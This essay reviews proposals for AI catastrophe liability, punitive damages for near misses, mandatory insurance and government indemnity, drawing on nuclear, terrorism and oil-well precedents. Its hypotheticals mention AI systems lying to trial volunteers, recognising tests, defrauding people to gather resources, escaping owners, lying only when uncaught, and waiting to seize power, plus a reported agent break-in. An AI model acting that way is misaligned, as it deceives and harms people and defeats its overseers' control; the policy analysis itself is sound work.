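Trout also objects that courts would estimate these risks ad hoc, with very different results from case to case. Weil would give juries evidence from model evaluations, which test what a system can do and how it tends to behave. For each route to a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it, and another would estimate the chance that a capable system would do it. If the first figure is 4% and the second is 5%, the chance of a catastrophe by that route is 0.2%. Adding up the expected harm from all the tested routes gives a lower bound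 for *N*, since evaluators will have missed some routes.

The jury would also have to avoid hindsight. Weil says the accident can help evaluators choose which routes to study, but *N* must be what a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand, using everything the developer knew or should have known. The calculation would therefore include the developer's private test results, though only after an accident and a lawsuit. Counting what the developer should have known also makes it harder for a developer to avoid punitive damages by refusing to run the tests.

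Small errors in these estimates have large effects. If the evaluators in the example put the second figure at 0.5% instead of 5%, the correct award falls from $19 billion to $1.9 billion. Evaluators may struggle to distinguish 0.5% from 5% through testing if the dangerous behaviour appears only in unusual circumstances, or if the system can recognise a test.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, asked Weil what the drug trial was a near miss for. Weil answered that this depends on the system's capabilities. A weak system that lied to volunteers might never have been able to do anything worse, while a strong one with longer-term goals might have tried to take power. He accepted that this takes away one of liability's attractions. A court can award compensatory damages by looking at how much harm occurred, without settling the argument about how dangerous AI is, but it has to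 take a position on that argument to award punitive damages.

He replies, as he does when defending liability in general, that regulators would have to judge the same risks earlier and with less information, whereas a jury has seen how a particular system failed. This is a good answer to people who prefer detailed safety rules, but a weaker one to Trout, who wants the state to charge for the risk in advance using estimates from a large group of experts.

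Weil also argues that juries don't have to be accurate. Developers respond to the award they expect on average, so errors in both directions should cancel out. This is true for awards the developer can easily pay. But suppose the right award is $40 billion, and juries are equally likely to choose $20 billion or $60 billion. If the developer has only $50 billion, it expects to pay $35 billion on average. The bigger the awards and the more they vary, the more the developer is undercharged.

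In almost every state, the damages for a death do not include what the victim's life was worth to the victim. A quick and painless extinction would leave no grieving relatives and no hospital bills, so a court that applied this rule literally would set the damages at zero. Weil doubts that any court would do this, but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

### Hanson's alternative

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a formula that leaves juries with less to estimate. It appears in *Foom Liability*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and he was looking for a policy that would help a lot if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. Developers would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance,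 and their total damages would be:

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

*H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a fixed amount that makes even a nearly harmless incident expensive, and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* here is the number of conditions, out of eight, that helped cause the accident, not the expected harm. The conditions are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, worked on a wide scope of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent owners, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole property.

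Suppose lawmakers set *M* at $10 million and *F* at 5. In the drug trial, *H* is also $10 million, and a jury might find that three conditions applied: agency, deception and negligent monitoring. The company would owe $20 million multiplied by 125 (5³), or $2.5 billion. If the jury found a fourth condition, that the system had a wide scope of tasks, the company would owe $12.5 billion.

That jump illustrates Weil's main criticism. He told AXRP that many of the conditions are matters of degree, so jurors would still have considerable discretion. He also considers weighting the conditions equally arbitrary. The formula is only loosely connected to how much harm the developer risked, which is what matters. A model that helped a terrorist make a weak pathogen might meet only one or two of the conditions, even if it had come close to causing a pandemic.

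A practical advantage of Hanson's version is that a developer could read the list and know which kinds of behaviour to prevent, without guessing what probability a jury would believe years later. But Hanson's version doesn't use what the developer knows about the size of its risk. Weil would accept a fixed statutory formula if someone found one that tracked the risk well and used quantities a jury could estimate, but he doesn't think the technical work is advanced enough yet.

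### Catastrophes without warnings

The proposal depends on near misses, and Trout doubts that they will be easy to find. Hanson thinks they should be common, because the foom scenario requires many things to go wrong together, and there should be many more cases in which only some of them do. A system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners without being able to do much damage. Weil gives the example of a system that defrauds people online to build up resources before someone shuts it down. A more recent candidate is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

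A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias expects near misses to come first, but describes how people who fear foom might answer. Those people might argue that an AI system clever enough to take over would also be clever enough to wait until it was nearly certain to succeed, so the most dangerous systems would produce the fewest warnings. The wait might be short if the system's abilities were growing quickly.

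Weil replies that the law can work without many near misses. It may work without any, as long as developers expect that a dangerous system would probably cause one before it caused a catastrophe. He adds that some systems will reveal themselves because their goals are narrow or short-term. The system in the drug trial, for example, might not care about being caught once the trial is over.

On The Cognitive Revolution, he said that liability can't handle risks of unpayable damages that come without warnings, and that a regulator should have the power to block a system that creates them. The same would apply to a system with a 5% chance of causing human extinction, because no award after a near miss could be large enough. He expects a law granting such powers to be very difficult to pass.

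### Lawyers and suppressed incidents

Trout's remaining objection is that punitive damages would send a noisy and indirect signal, and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. The running example suggests he is right to worry. If near misses occur in 10% of years and the award is $19 billion, a legal team expected to cut the award by a quarter would save the developer $475 million a year. The developer could hire the team and still gain by buying A. But if the lawyers could cut the award by three-quarters, A would save the developer only about $288 million and would no longer be worth its $300 million cost.

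Weil thinks the signal would still matter inside companies. He imagines a developer whose new model has failed a safety test. The developer could cheaply retrain the model to remove the behaviour the test found, or it could do something slow and expensive, such as delaying the release. Some employees already want the second option for ethical reasons, and the threat of punitive damages would let them argue that it is also better for profits.

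However, the cheap option might be more profitable. Suppose retraining removes four-fifths of the near misses, so that they occur in 2% of years, but leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. If courts don't notice and keep awarding $19 billion, the developer's expected punitive damages fall from $1.9 billion a year to $380 million. If courts do notice, they will want to award $95 billion, but the developer can pay only $50 billion, so its expected payments still fall to about $1 billion a year. Either way, the developer saves at least $900 million a year.

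Weil acknowledged this danger on AXRP, saying that developers might "iron out" the accidents that lead to damages without solving the underlying problem. His formula offers some protection because it uses *EP* to assign more of the punitive damages to accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. If deception is strongly linked to catastrophe and factual errors are not, the developer gains more by preventing deception. But this protection depends on the developer making the system more honest. A developer that trained the system to lie only when nobody could catch it would avoid the same damages.

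## Mandatory insurance and what insurers can know

A developer pays punitive damages only after an accident and a lawsuit, but it pays premiums for mandatory insurance every year. The premium depends on how risky the insurer thinks the developer is. The insurer therefore has to make the estimate that Weil would leave to a jury, and make it before there is an accident to study.

### Turning a later loss into a present cost

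Under strict liability alone, a developer that underestimates its risk can act on that belief until a catastrophe proves it wrong. If it must buy insurance, it pays a premium based on the insurer's estimate. Trout considers this a major benefit of a mandate because, like van der Merwe and colleagues, he suspects that the leading AI companies underestimate the danger most. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize. Insurers can suffer from it too, but they have learned to charge extra for risks they don't understand.

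An insurer pays only what the developer legally owes, so an insurance mandate depends on developers being liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, their comments on draft advice to California. If a gap in the law, a safe harbour or weak enforcement lets developers avoid paying for some harm, their insurers avoid it too, and premiums no longer reflect the risk. For example, if a statute protected every certified developer from claims after a catastrophe, a developer could hold all the insurance the law required, and its insurer would have no reason to care whether it bought Precaution A.

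An insurer also has to measure a developer's risk to set a premium. This is awkward for Weil, who supports mandatory insurance but doubts that anyone can measure AI risk well enough to tax it. Weil and Arnold accept that the difficulty of modelling some risks may limit what insurance can achieve.

The type of liability also affects an insurer's incentive to improve safety. Under negligence, an insurer can reduce claims by helping its customers look careful. Trout adds that a single insurer covering the whole industry might prefer low safety standards, because courts judge carelessness partly by what other companies do. If the insurer paid for a better safety technique and one developer adopted it, the others would look careless. Such an insurer would help the worst companies catch up but might not help the best ones improve. Strict liability removes this problem because a developer's liability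 doesn't depend on what other companies do.

Trout would also make the developer exclusively liable, which lawyers call channelling. Otherwise the insurers of the developer, its cloud provider and its customers might all have to set aside capital for the same disaster. In his 2024 paper, he also proposes capping the developer's liability to keep premiums affordable, and suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would lead to little extra care. But in the running example, A pays for itself only when $300 billion is at stake. With a $200 billion cap, the developer would not buy A, even if someone sold that much cover at a fair price.

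### The insurer's tools

The most obvious tool is the premium, since an insurer can charge less if it can see that a customer has become safer. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and volunteers then became 30% safer.

Insurers also use deductibles, which make the customer pay the first part of any loss. A $100 million deductible would give a developer a good reason to prevent near misses, but it would add no incentive to prevent a trillion-dollar catastrophe, because the developer would lose everything it owned anyway.

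An insurer can also refuse to sell cover unless the customer takes certain precautions. Many cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, which makes people prove their identity in more than one way to log in. An AI insurer might require protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to hijack a model that reads it. The insurer can inspect the customer to check that it has taken the required precautions, and can refuse to pay a claim if it hasn't. Refusing to pay punishes the developer but also leaves victims with less money, so a mandate meant to protect strangers would have to restrict such refusals.

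Some insurers pay for safety research. An AI company that discovers a new safety technique pays the whole cost, while its competitors can copy the result. An insurer that covers all of them gains from every accident the technique prevents. American car insurers jointly funded an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes, and insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. Competition between insurers weakens this incentive, because once one insurer has made a customer safer, another can offer that customer a lower price. Trout cites evidence that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses.

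These tools may not outweigh moral hazard. In the studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews, cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, or improved their behaviour only slightly. Cover for rare disasters, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have made companies more careful overall. Insurers do worse when the harm involves deliberate misuse, or when claims arrive decades later, as they did with asbestos.

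### What happened in Texas

Texas provides some of the best evidence on whether a mandate can make judgment-proof companies more careful. At the end of an oil or gas well's life, someone has to seal it to stop it from leaking methane or polluting groundwater. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A small producer could avoid the cost by going bankrupt and leaving its wells to the state.

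In 2001, Texas passed a law that required oil and gas producers to buy private cover for environmental damage they could not afford. Producers could meet the requirement with a bond, a guarantee that an insurer or bank will pay if the producer doesn't. The price depended on the producer's finances and safety record. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to measure the law's effects. Large producers are a useful comparison because they could already pay for most of the damage they caused, so the law should have changed their behaviour much less.

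The results fit the theory. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, compares violations of water-protection rules in the two years before the law passed with those in the two years after. Violations by small producers fell noticeably, while those by large producers showed no meaningful change. Many small producers cut their output, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Some high-cost production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped.

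The law therefore reduced activity as well as increasing care. Some of the companies that left may have been worth keeping, because a bond costs more than the expected damage once the seller adds its expenses. A producer that can't get a bond may have to deposit the full amount in cash, which can cost it 10% or more of that amount each year.

AI developers would be much harder to insure than oil producers. The United States has nearly a million producing wells, and the cost of sealing one is fairly predictable. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, and none has yet caused a trillion-dollar catastrophe. A company that issues a bond for an oil producer can also usually recover what it pays out from the producer, so a bond creates less moral hazard than ordinary liability insurance.

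The law did not end the problem. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized* (2026), a later study of Texas and three other states by Boomhower and two other economists found that large companies transfer low-value wells to smaller, less profitable companies, and that these transfers are associated with greater environmental risk. To stop AI companies from using subsidiaries in the same way, a mandate would have to apply to whoever carries out the dangerous activity, however small the company.

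### Two kinds of mandate

Trout has proposed a detailed insurance mandate for frontier AI that could bring business to his employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which helps insurers price AI risk and provide AI cover. He says that he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* also argues for AI insurance. Trout wrote it with Dattani and Kvist, who founded AIUC, while he was consulting for the company.

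Trout compares a mandate he thinks would fail with one he thinks would work.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small accidents | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for threats such as infrastructure failure or biological weapons |
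| Captives | Allowed | Banned |
| Financial strength of insurer | No minimum rating | A high rating |

Insurers would probably be willing to sell the shallow policies. Several that specialise in unusual risks would compete for customers, and might charge too little at first to collect data on claims. They could then adjust their prices as claims came in. That is a reasonable way to price frequent, small accidents, but it can't work for a catastrophe that might happen only once. Trout is almost certain that insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them.

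The largest companies would not need an outside insurer. Google's parent and Microsoft already have captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. A captive is unlikely to challenge its owner's optimism about its own models. In the running example, a broad and shallow mandate would mostly reward Precaution B, which the developer takes anyway.

The narrow mandate would force an outside insurer to risk a large sum on a few companies. The insurer could not safely wait for claims, so it would have to investigate how a catastrophe might happen and what would prevent it. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million receive a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

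The ban on captives is harder to justify on economic theory alone. A company that insures itself keeps its own money at stake, so the insurance creates no moral hazard. Trout acknowledges that theorists disagree about whether to require companies to buy insurance or to hold enough assets. Requiring assets may work better for encouraging precautions that make an accident less likely, and requiring insurance for encouraging those that make it less severe. His case for an outside insurer depends on problems he sees in the AI industry, especially overconfidence and the race for market share.

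### Who would sell the policies?

After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few might offer up to several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of around 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Cyber policies typically cost between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit. He expects nobody would sell cover much beyond $500 million.

This is far below the largest policies that airlines and nuclear operators can buy. Insurers know much more about those industries. For AI catastrophes, they have almost no court decisions or past losses to learn from, and the technology changes quickly. The risk would also be hard to spread across many policies, since there are few frontier developers and one disaster could use up decades of premiums. Insurers have to hold capital for that disaster, and they can usually earn money more safely by using it to back ordinary policies.

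A law that required $2 billion of cover could therefore stop frontier AI development because nobody would sell the policy. To avoid that, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would pay according to its risk and level of activity, and the mutual would return any surplus to its members. Engineers from AI companies could work for it temporarily, as engineers do in similar programmes in the nuclear industry. Trout argues that mutuals have the best record of reducing losses, partly because members put pressure on each other.

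If developers refused to cooperate, the government could force insurers to offer cover together through a pool known as a joint underwriting association. Trout expects such a pool to cost developers more than a mutual and to spend less on safety, so the threat of one should make a mutual more attractive. Either way, one insurer would probably cover the whole industry.

A mutual would give developers a way to share safety information, but a developer may hesitate to show its unpublished test results to an engineer on loan from a competitor, because they can reveal what it is building.

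Critics worry that an insurer with this much power would lobby to limit developers' liability. Trout replies that a study of American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence. This is only mildly reassuring, because those insurers did not have a monopoly on covering a handful of very rich companies.

### What $2 billion of cover would change

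In the running example, a $2 billion policy at a rate of 10% would cost the developer $200 million a year. If the insurer halved the premium when the developer bought A, the developer would save $100 million, plus $50 million of its own expected losses, as it does under strict liability. The total is half of what A costs, so the developer would lose $150 million a year by buying it. At the same rate, the policy would have to cover $5 billion for the developer to break even on A.

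Even the $100 million saving is optimistic. With a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe, the insurer would expect to pay only $4 million a year for catastrophes. The rest of the premium would cover smaller accidents, expenses, and the insurer's uncertainty and cost of capital. If the insurer cut the premium only by the amount A saved it in expected claims, the discount would be $2 million.

The mandate does almost nothing about the judgment-proof problem here, because the developer has $50 billion and could pay any claim that the policy covers. It could even make the developer less careful about harms below $2 billion, because the insurer would now pay for them. The benefit would have to come from the insurer judging the risk independently, which could help it correct a developer that was too optimistic or too worried about its competitors.

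Conditions of cover could make the developer buy A, even though the premium can't. If the law banned the developer from operating without cover, and the insurer refused to cover it without A, the developer would have to buy A or close. But the insurer would save only $2 million in expected claims by making the developer spend $300 million, and an insurer with competitors would lose the customer. A compulsory pool with a monopoly could insist on A without losing business, but it would gain little.

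A mutual has a different problem, because its members would be imposing the cost on themselves. They might still do it if a catastrophe at one company would hurt all of them. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned the public against nuclear power, and Trout thinks an AI disaster could do the same to AI. A would be worthwhile to the members as a group only if the other members expected to lose about $250 billion from a catastrophe. That is plausible, since it is about a quarter of Anthropic's valuation in its latest funding round.

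### Lessons from cyber insurance

An insurer can only make a precaution a condition of cover if it knows that the precaution works. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers will learn enough about AI risks, because they have struggled to understand cyber risks for more than two decades. Companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, so insurers had little information about how often they happened or what they cost. Early policies mostly covered stolen personal data because state laws did require companies to report that. After insurers had collected more claims data, attackers changed their methods. A wave of ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

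Insurers also struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed important details about how a company had set up its defences. More thorough checks would have annoyed customers, who could go to a competitor. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and better security often earned no discount. In the running example, a premium based on revenue would not fall if the developer bought A.

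Insurers sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. After an incident, the lawyers they provided might discourage investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case a victim used the report in court. Insurers then lost evidence about which defences worked. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers will likewise protect customers from lawsuits without making anyone safer. They expect the technical problems to be worse in AI, where few insurers have the necessary experts and there is less agreement on which safeguards to require.

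In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) agrees that these dangers are real but argues that cyber insurers have begun to overcome them. Some now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, and they have agreed on a few defences that every customer should have. He also thinks AI systems are easier to test than nuclear plants. An insurer can cheaply hire people to attack a live model and see how it fails (red-teaming), though this helps less with models that can recognise a test.

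His other answer is that even a crude premium discourages excessive activity. A premium based on size makes a developer pay more as it expands, whether or not the insurer can judge its safety work. This is true, but the effect may be too small. The first section described a line of work that earned $500 million a year and caused $2 billion of expected harm. After a $200 million premium and $100 million of expected liability, the developer would still make $200 million from that work.

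### Inspecting nuclear plants

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurers that covers nuclear plants for harm to outsiders, is Trout's best example of an insurer that understands a dangerous technology. It employs nuclear engineers, who inspect each plant and give it an Engineering Rating Factor. A poor rating adds a surcharge to the plant's premium. Trout reports that the ratings correlate with the government regulator's findings and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that usually keeps the index private. ANI's engineers therefore seem to have found real differences between plants.

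The industry's institute has considerable power of its own. Plant owners that belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual, must also join the institute. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the regulator, and two of the company's top executives lost their jobs. Insurers and the institute may deserve some credit for the large fall in serious incidents at American plants, but their contribution is hard to separate from the regulator's.

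Nuclear insurers may also have estimated the risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected reactor core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The estimate in the latest government report at the time was once in 20,000 years. A later study of actual incidents found that the insurers' figure was closer.

This is encouraging, but a premium is an imperfect guide to what an insurer believes. It includes profit and extra charges for uncertainty, which make the implied risk look higher, so the insurers may have been right partly because they were cautious. ANI also has advantages that an AI insurer would lack. A nuclear plant stays much the same for decades, so engineers can reinspect it and build on what they learned before, while a developer may replace its best model within months. ANI also limits how much it can lose.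 Adjusted for inflation, its maximum cover has not grown substantially since 1957, and the government provides protection for larger losses.

### Expected and unexpected disasters

Trout also looked at how insurers have handled cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism. He concludes that insurers price catastrophes reasonably well when they know they are covering them, even if the probabilities are very uncertain. They do badly when a disaster affects policies in a way they hadn't considered.

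Cyber insurers had a good year in 2017, with claims of only 32.4% of premiums, despite two major attacks, one of which, NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion. But their policies often had low limits and excluded catastrophes, so the result is little evidence of whether they could have priced a much larger loss. Trout attributes cyber insurers' heavy losses in 2020 and 2021 mainly to the pandemic, when companies suddenly moved their staff to remote work and created new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. That can't be the whole explanation if, as Schwarcz and Wolff say, the ransomware wave began in 2019.

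Life insurers had planned for an epidemic and coped fairly well with the pandemic. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Many thought their policies excluded pandemics, but some courts disagreed.

Terrorism surprised insurers even more. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they generally included it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many then stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The US government eventually intervened to support the market.

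These cases show that insurers who know AI might cause a disaster also have to work out which of their policies would cover it. If AI caused a power grid failure, for example, claims might come from factories, hospitals and homeowners who had never used AI. Trout wants insurers to rehearse such disasters, as the federal terrorism insurance programme requires. An insurer would choose a specific event, work out who would suffer losses and add up the claims it would have to pay. It could then change its prices or require precautions before such an event happened.

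Such exercises may also lead insurers to drop the risk. In the late 1990s, insurers worried that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000, so they excluded the resulting losses from many policies and pushed customers to fix their systems. Under a mandate that banned exclusions, AI insurers could only push customers to fix their systems.

### The AI insurance market in 2026

By January 2026, several start-ups, including AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, were competing to help insurers price AI risk and provide dedicated cover. Their main market is businesses that want to buy AI products but don't know whether to trust the companies selling them. Insurance can reassure them, but it mostly concerns harm to customers, not to strangers.

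Some large insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* suggests this could improve safety. Insurers were similarly nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s, and their demands helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Companies may likewise have to adopt safer practices to regain AI cover. This seems more likely for everyday AI products than for catastrophes, where insurers don't yet know what precautions to demand.

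Insurance policies that don't mention AI may still cover some of the harm it causes, even though the insurer didn't charge for that risk. Trout warns that a disaster could make insurers withdraw this cover suddenly, as they did with terrorism. Cover for AI developers is already scarce. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough insurance even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they faced, which concerned harms much smaller than a catastrophe.

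In his January article, Trout still proposed mandatory catastrophe cover for frontier developers, but more cautiously than before. He suggested that the government first encourage developers to form a mutual insurer voluntarily, and require insurance only if that failed. Federal law already protects insurers from many antitrust claims, although a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a competitor.

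California's 2025 reporting law, SB 53, does not require developers to carry insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff think reporting should come first, because insurers need the information before they can do much good. They argue that if the government had made companies report cyberattacks twenty years ago, insurers would now know far more about which defences work.

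## Government indemnity in nuclear power, terrorism insurance and space launch

Even a successful insurance mandate would leave most of the loss from a catastrophe uninsured. In the running example, an insurer might pay the first $2 billion of a $1 trillion loss, and the developer could pay another $50 billion before it went bankrupt. A government could promise to pay the rest. The United States has made similar promises to nuclear operators, terrorism insurers and rocket companies. It charges most of them nothing, and those that do pay a fee can't lower it by operating more safely.

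### Indemnity, caps, reinsurance and bailouts

If the state indemnifies the developer for everything above $2 billion, then after a $1 trillion catastrophe the insurer pays $2 billion, taxpayers pay $998 billion, and the developer keeps its $50 billion.

A liability cap protects the developer at the victims' expense. If an accident causes $1 trillion in harm and the law caps the developer's liability at $2 billion, the victims collect $2 billion and bear the other $998 billion themselves.

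Under government reinsurance, the developer buys a policy from an insurer, and the state reimburses the insurer for part of what it pays out. The insurer still sets the premium and decides which precautions to require. Trout prefers indemnity for uninsurable AI risks because it lets the government change developers' incentives directly, without an insurer in between. But the government then has to judge each developer's risk itself.

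A bailout is a rescue that the state decides on after a disaster, so nobody pays for it in advance and the state can't use it to demand precautions.

Real laws mix these arrangements. The Price-Anderson Act, the main American law on nuclear liability, began as a government indemnity and now mostly caps liability.

### Why a state makes the promise

When commercial nuclear power began in the 1950s, American insurers formed a pool that offered $60 million of liability cover per plant. No other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million, but a serious nuclear accident could cost far more than $60 million. The government wanted reactors built, but electricity companies were reluctant to build them with such limited cover. According to the *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress* (Doane, 2021), Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act both to guarantee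 money for victims and to stop the threat of enormous claims from keeping companies out of the industry.

Another reason is that the state will probably pay after a disaster anyway. Japan required its nuclear operators to have about $1.1 billion available for claims. A draft report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), attached to Christopher Hanson's *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2021), puts the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident at over $200 billion, including the cost of replacing power from other reactors that shut down. The Japanese government provided about $60 billion in bonds to help the plant's owner, TEPCO, compensate people. In return, TEPCO had to accept unlimited liability, cut its costs and cooperate with an investigation of its management.

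Trout argues that a government can't credibly promise to abandon victims or let a critical industry collapse, so it already carries the risk and can reduce its exposure by making companies contribute beforehand. His 2025 article uses the term "charity hazard" for the way an expected bailout limits what a company thinks it can lose.

This is a good argument for charging developers, but it doesn't distinguish between compensating victims and rescuing the developer. If the state compensates victims but lets the developer go bankrupt, the developer still loses its $50 billion. Only a rescue of the developer makes it less careful. If the developer in the running example thought it had an even chance of being rescued, Precaution A would save it $25 million a year instead of $50 million.

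### The Price-Anderson Act

The original Act of 1957 provided up to $500 million of federal money on top of the $60 million of private insurance, and capped liability at the total. In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal money with contributions from the industry. Supporters of the change argued that indemnity had given a young industry time to establish a safety record, and that the companies could now carry their own risks. By 1982, according to Doane, federal indemnity had effectively ended for large operating reactors.

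The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current layers for reactors of at least 100 megawatts:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | A pool of private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Industry contributions | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5% more, for a total of about $16.3 billion |
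| Anything further | Whoever Congress chooses, if anyone | Not fixed |

Owners pay their contributions only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If the damage exceeds the cap, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action Congress considers necessary, but the Act includes no source of funding for that action.

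The industry accepts this arrangement because the cap limits how much a power company in New York might have to pay for an accident in California. Insurers lobbied for the cap, and a representative of the insurance pool told a Senate committee in 2002 that very few companies would agree to share the responsibility without it.

The government still indemnifies operators of smaller reactors, whose total liability is capped at $560 million, and contractors who run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy. It pays the contractors' entire liability, up to $16.6 billion, and uses fines and criminal penalties to keep them careful. The Department of Energy (2023) says this indemnity supports safe practices and has no adequate alternative.

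Congress has extended the authority to cover new reactors until 31 December 2065. Reactors already covered stay covered for as long as they operate.

### What a reactor owner saves by becoming safer

Reactor operators paid an annual fee for the federal indemnity of $30 per 1,000 kilowatts of licensed thermal capacity. The operator of a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal capacity therefore paid $90,000 a year for $500 million of cover. That would have been a fair price if an accident used up the whole indemnity about once every 5,600 years of operation.

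The owner could reduce this fee by building a smaller reactor, but not by training operators better or installing a backup cooling system. Trout criticizes the fee for this, and the same criticism applies to any charge based only on size. The NRC lowered the fee in steps as private cover replaced federal cover, but never linked it to safety. Smaller reactors still pay the fee. Large operating reactors pay a token fee, although the government no longer indemnifies them. The legal minimum is $100 a year, and collecting it costs the NRC about $45.

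The industry's own contributions also give each owner little financial reason to reduce the risk of an accident. The draft report that Hanson approved lists estimates of the costliest accident at several reactors, taken from the owners' applications to renew their licences. At Fermi 2, a reactor in Michigan, that accident would do an estimated $56.8 billion of damage outside the plant and has a chance of about seven in a million each year. Halving that chance would prevent about $200,000 of expected harm a year, but it would reduce the owner's expected contribution for that reactor by only about $600, because all the other owners share the bill.

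Private insurance adds another small incentive. Halving the chance of the accident would reduce the insurers' expected payment by about $1,800. Insurers inspect plants and adjust premiums for their operating records, but a reactor's size and location usually affect the price most. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, so even a generous discount would not pay for much safety equipment.

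The draft report accepts that limiting an owner's liability creates moral hazard, because the owner then has little financial reason to concentrate on preventing the largest releases.

A meltdown would destroy the reactor, which gives its owner another strong reason to prevent one. After the Three Mile Island accident, the insurance pools paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million. An AI developer may have less of its own property at risk. If a model escaped and damaged other people's computers, the developer's data centres could keep running normally.

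Rules based on size can also influence what companies build. The Congressional Research Service describes a NuScale design with six 77-megawatt reactors. Because each is below 100 megawatts, the whole plant would need at most $74 million of private insurance and would pay nothing towards other owners' accidents. A single reactor with the same total output would need $500 million and would have to contribute. The smaller reactors may well be safer, but the lower requirements would apply even if they weren't.

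### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call Price-Anderson a subsidy because nuclear companies don't pay for insurance against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that the government has never paid a claim for a commercial reactor under the Act, and that no accident has used up even the primary insurance. That record doesn't settle whether the Act is a subsidy, because free coverage is valuable to a company even if it never makes a claim.

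The value of the liability limit depends on how often very rare accidents happen. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that, under the rules Congress adopted in 1988, the limit was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and arrived at about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor. For 95 reactors, and ignoring inflation, the total ranges from about $57 million to $2.1 billion a year.

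The figures for Fermi 2 show why the range is so wide. An accident costing $56.8 billion would exceed today's cap by about $40 billion. If the chance of such an accident is seven in a million each year, the subsidy is the expected uncovered cost, about $290,000 a year. But in 1981, insurers' premiums implied that damage to a reactor's core was 50 times as likely as the government thought (see the previous section). If the estimate for Fermi 2 were too low by the same factor, the subsidy would be more than $14 million a year.

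An owner can have very little incentive to reduce risk even when the subsidy is small. Charging each owner a flat $290,000 would remove the subsidy for this accident at Fermi 2, but halving the risk would still save the owner only a few hundred dollars.

### Terrorism insurance

When insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, lenders would not finance large buildings, so construction projects stalled (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) restored this cover through government reinsurance. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, which may refuse it, and the Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026).

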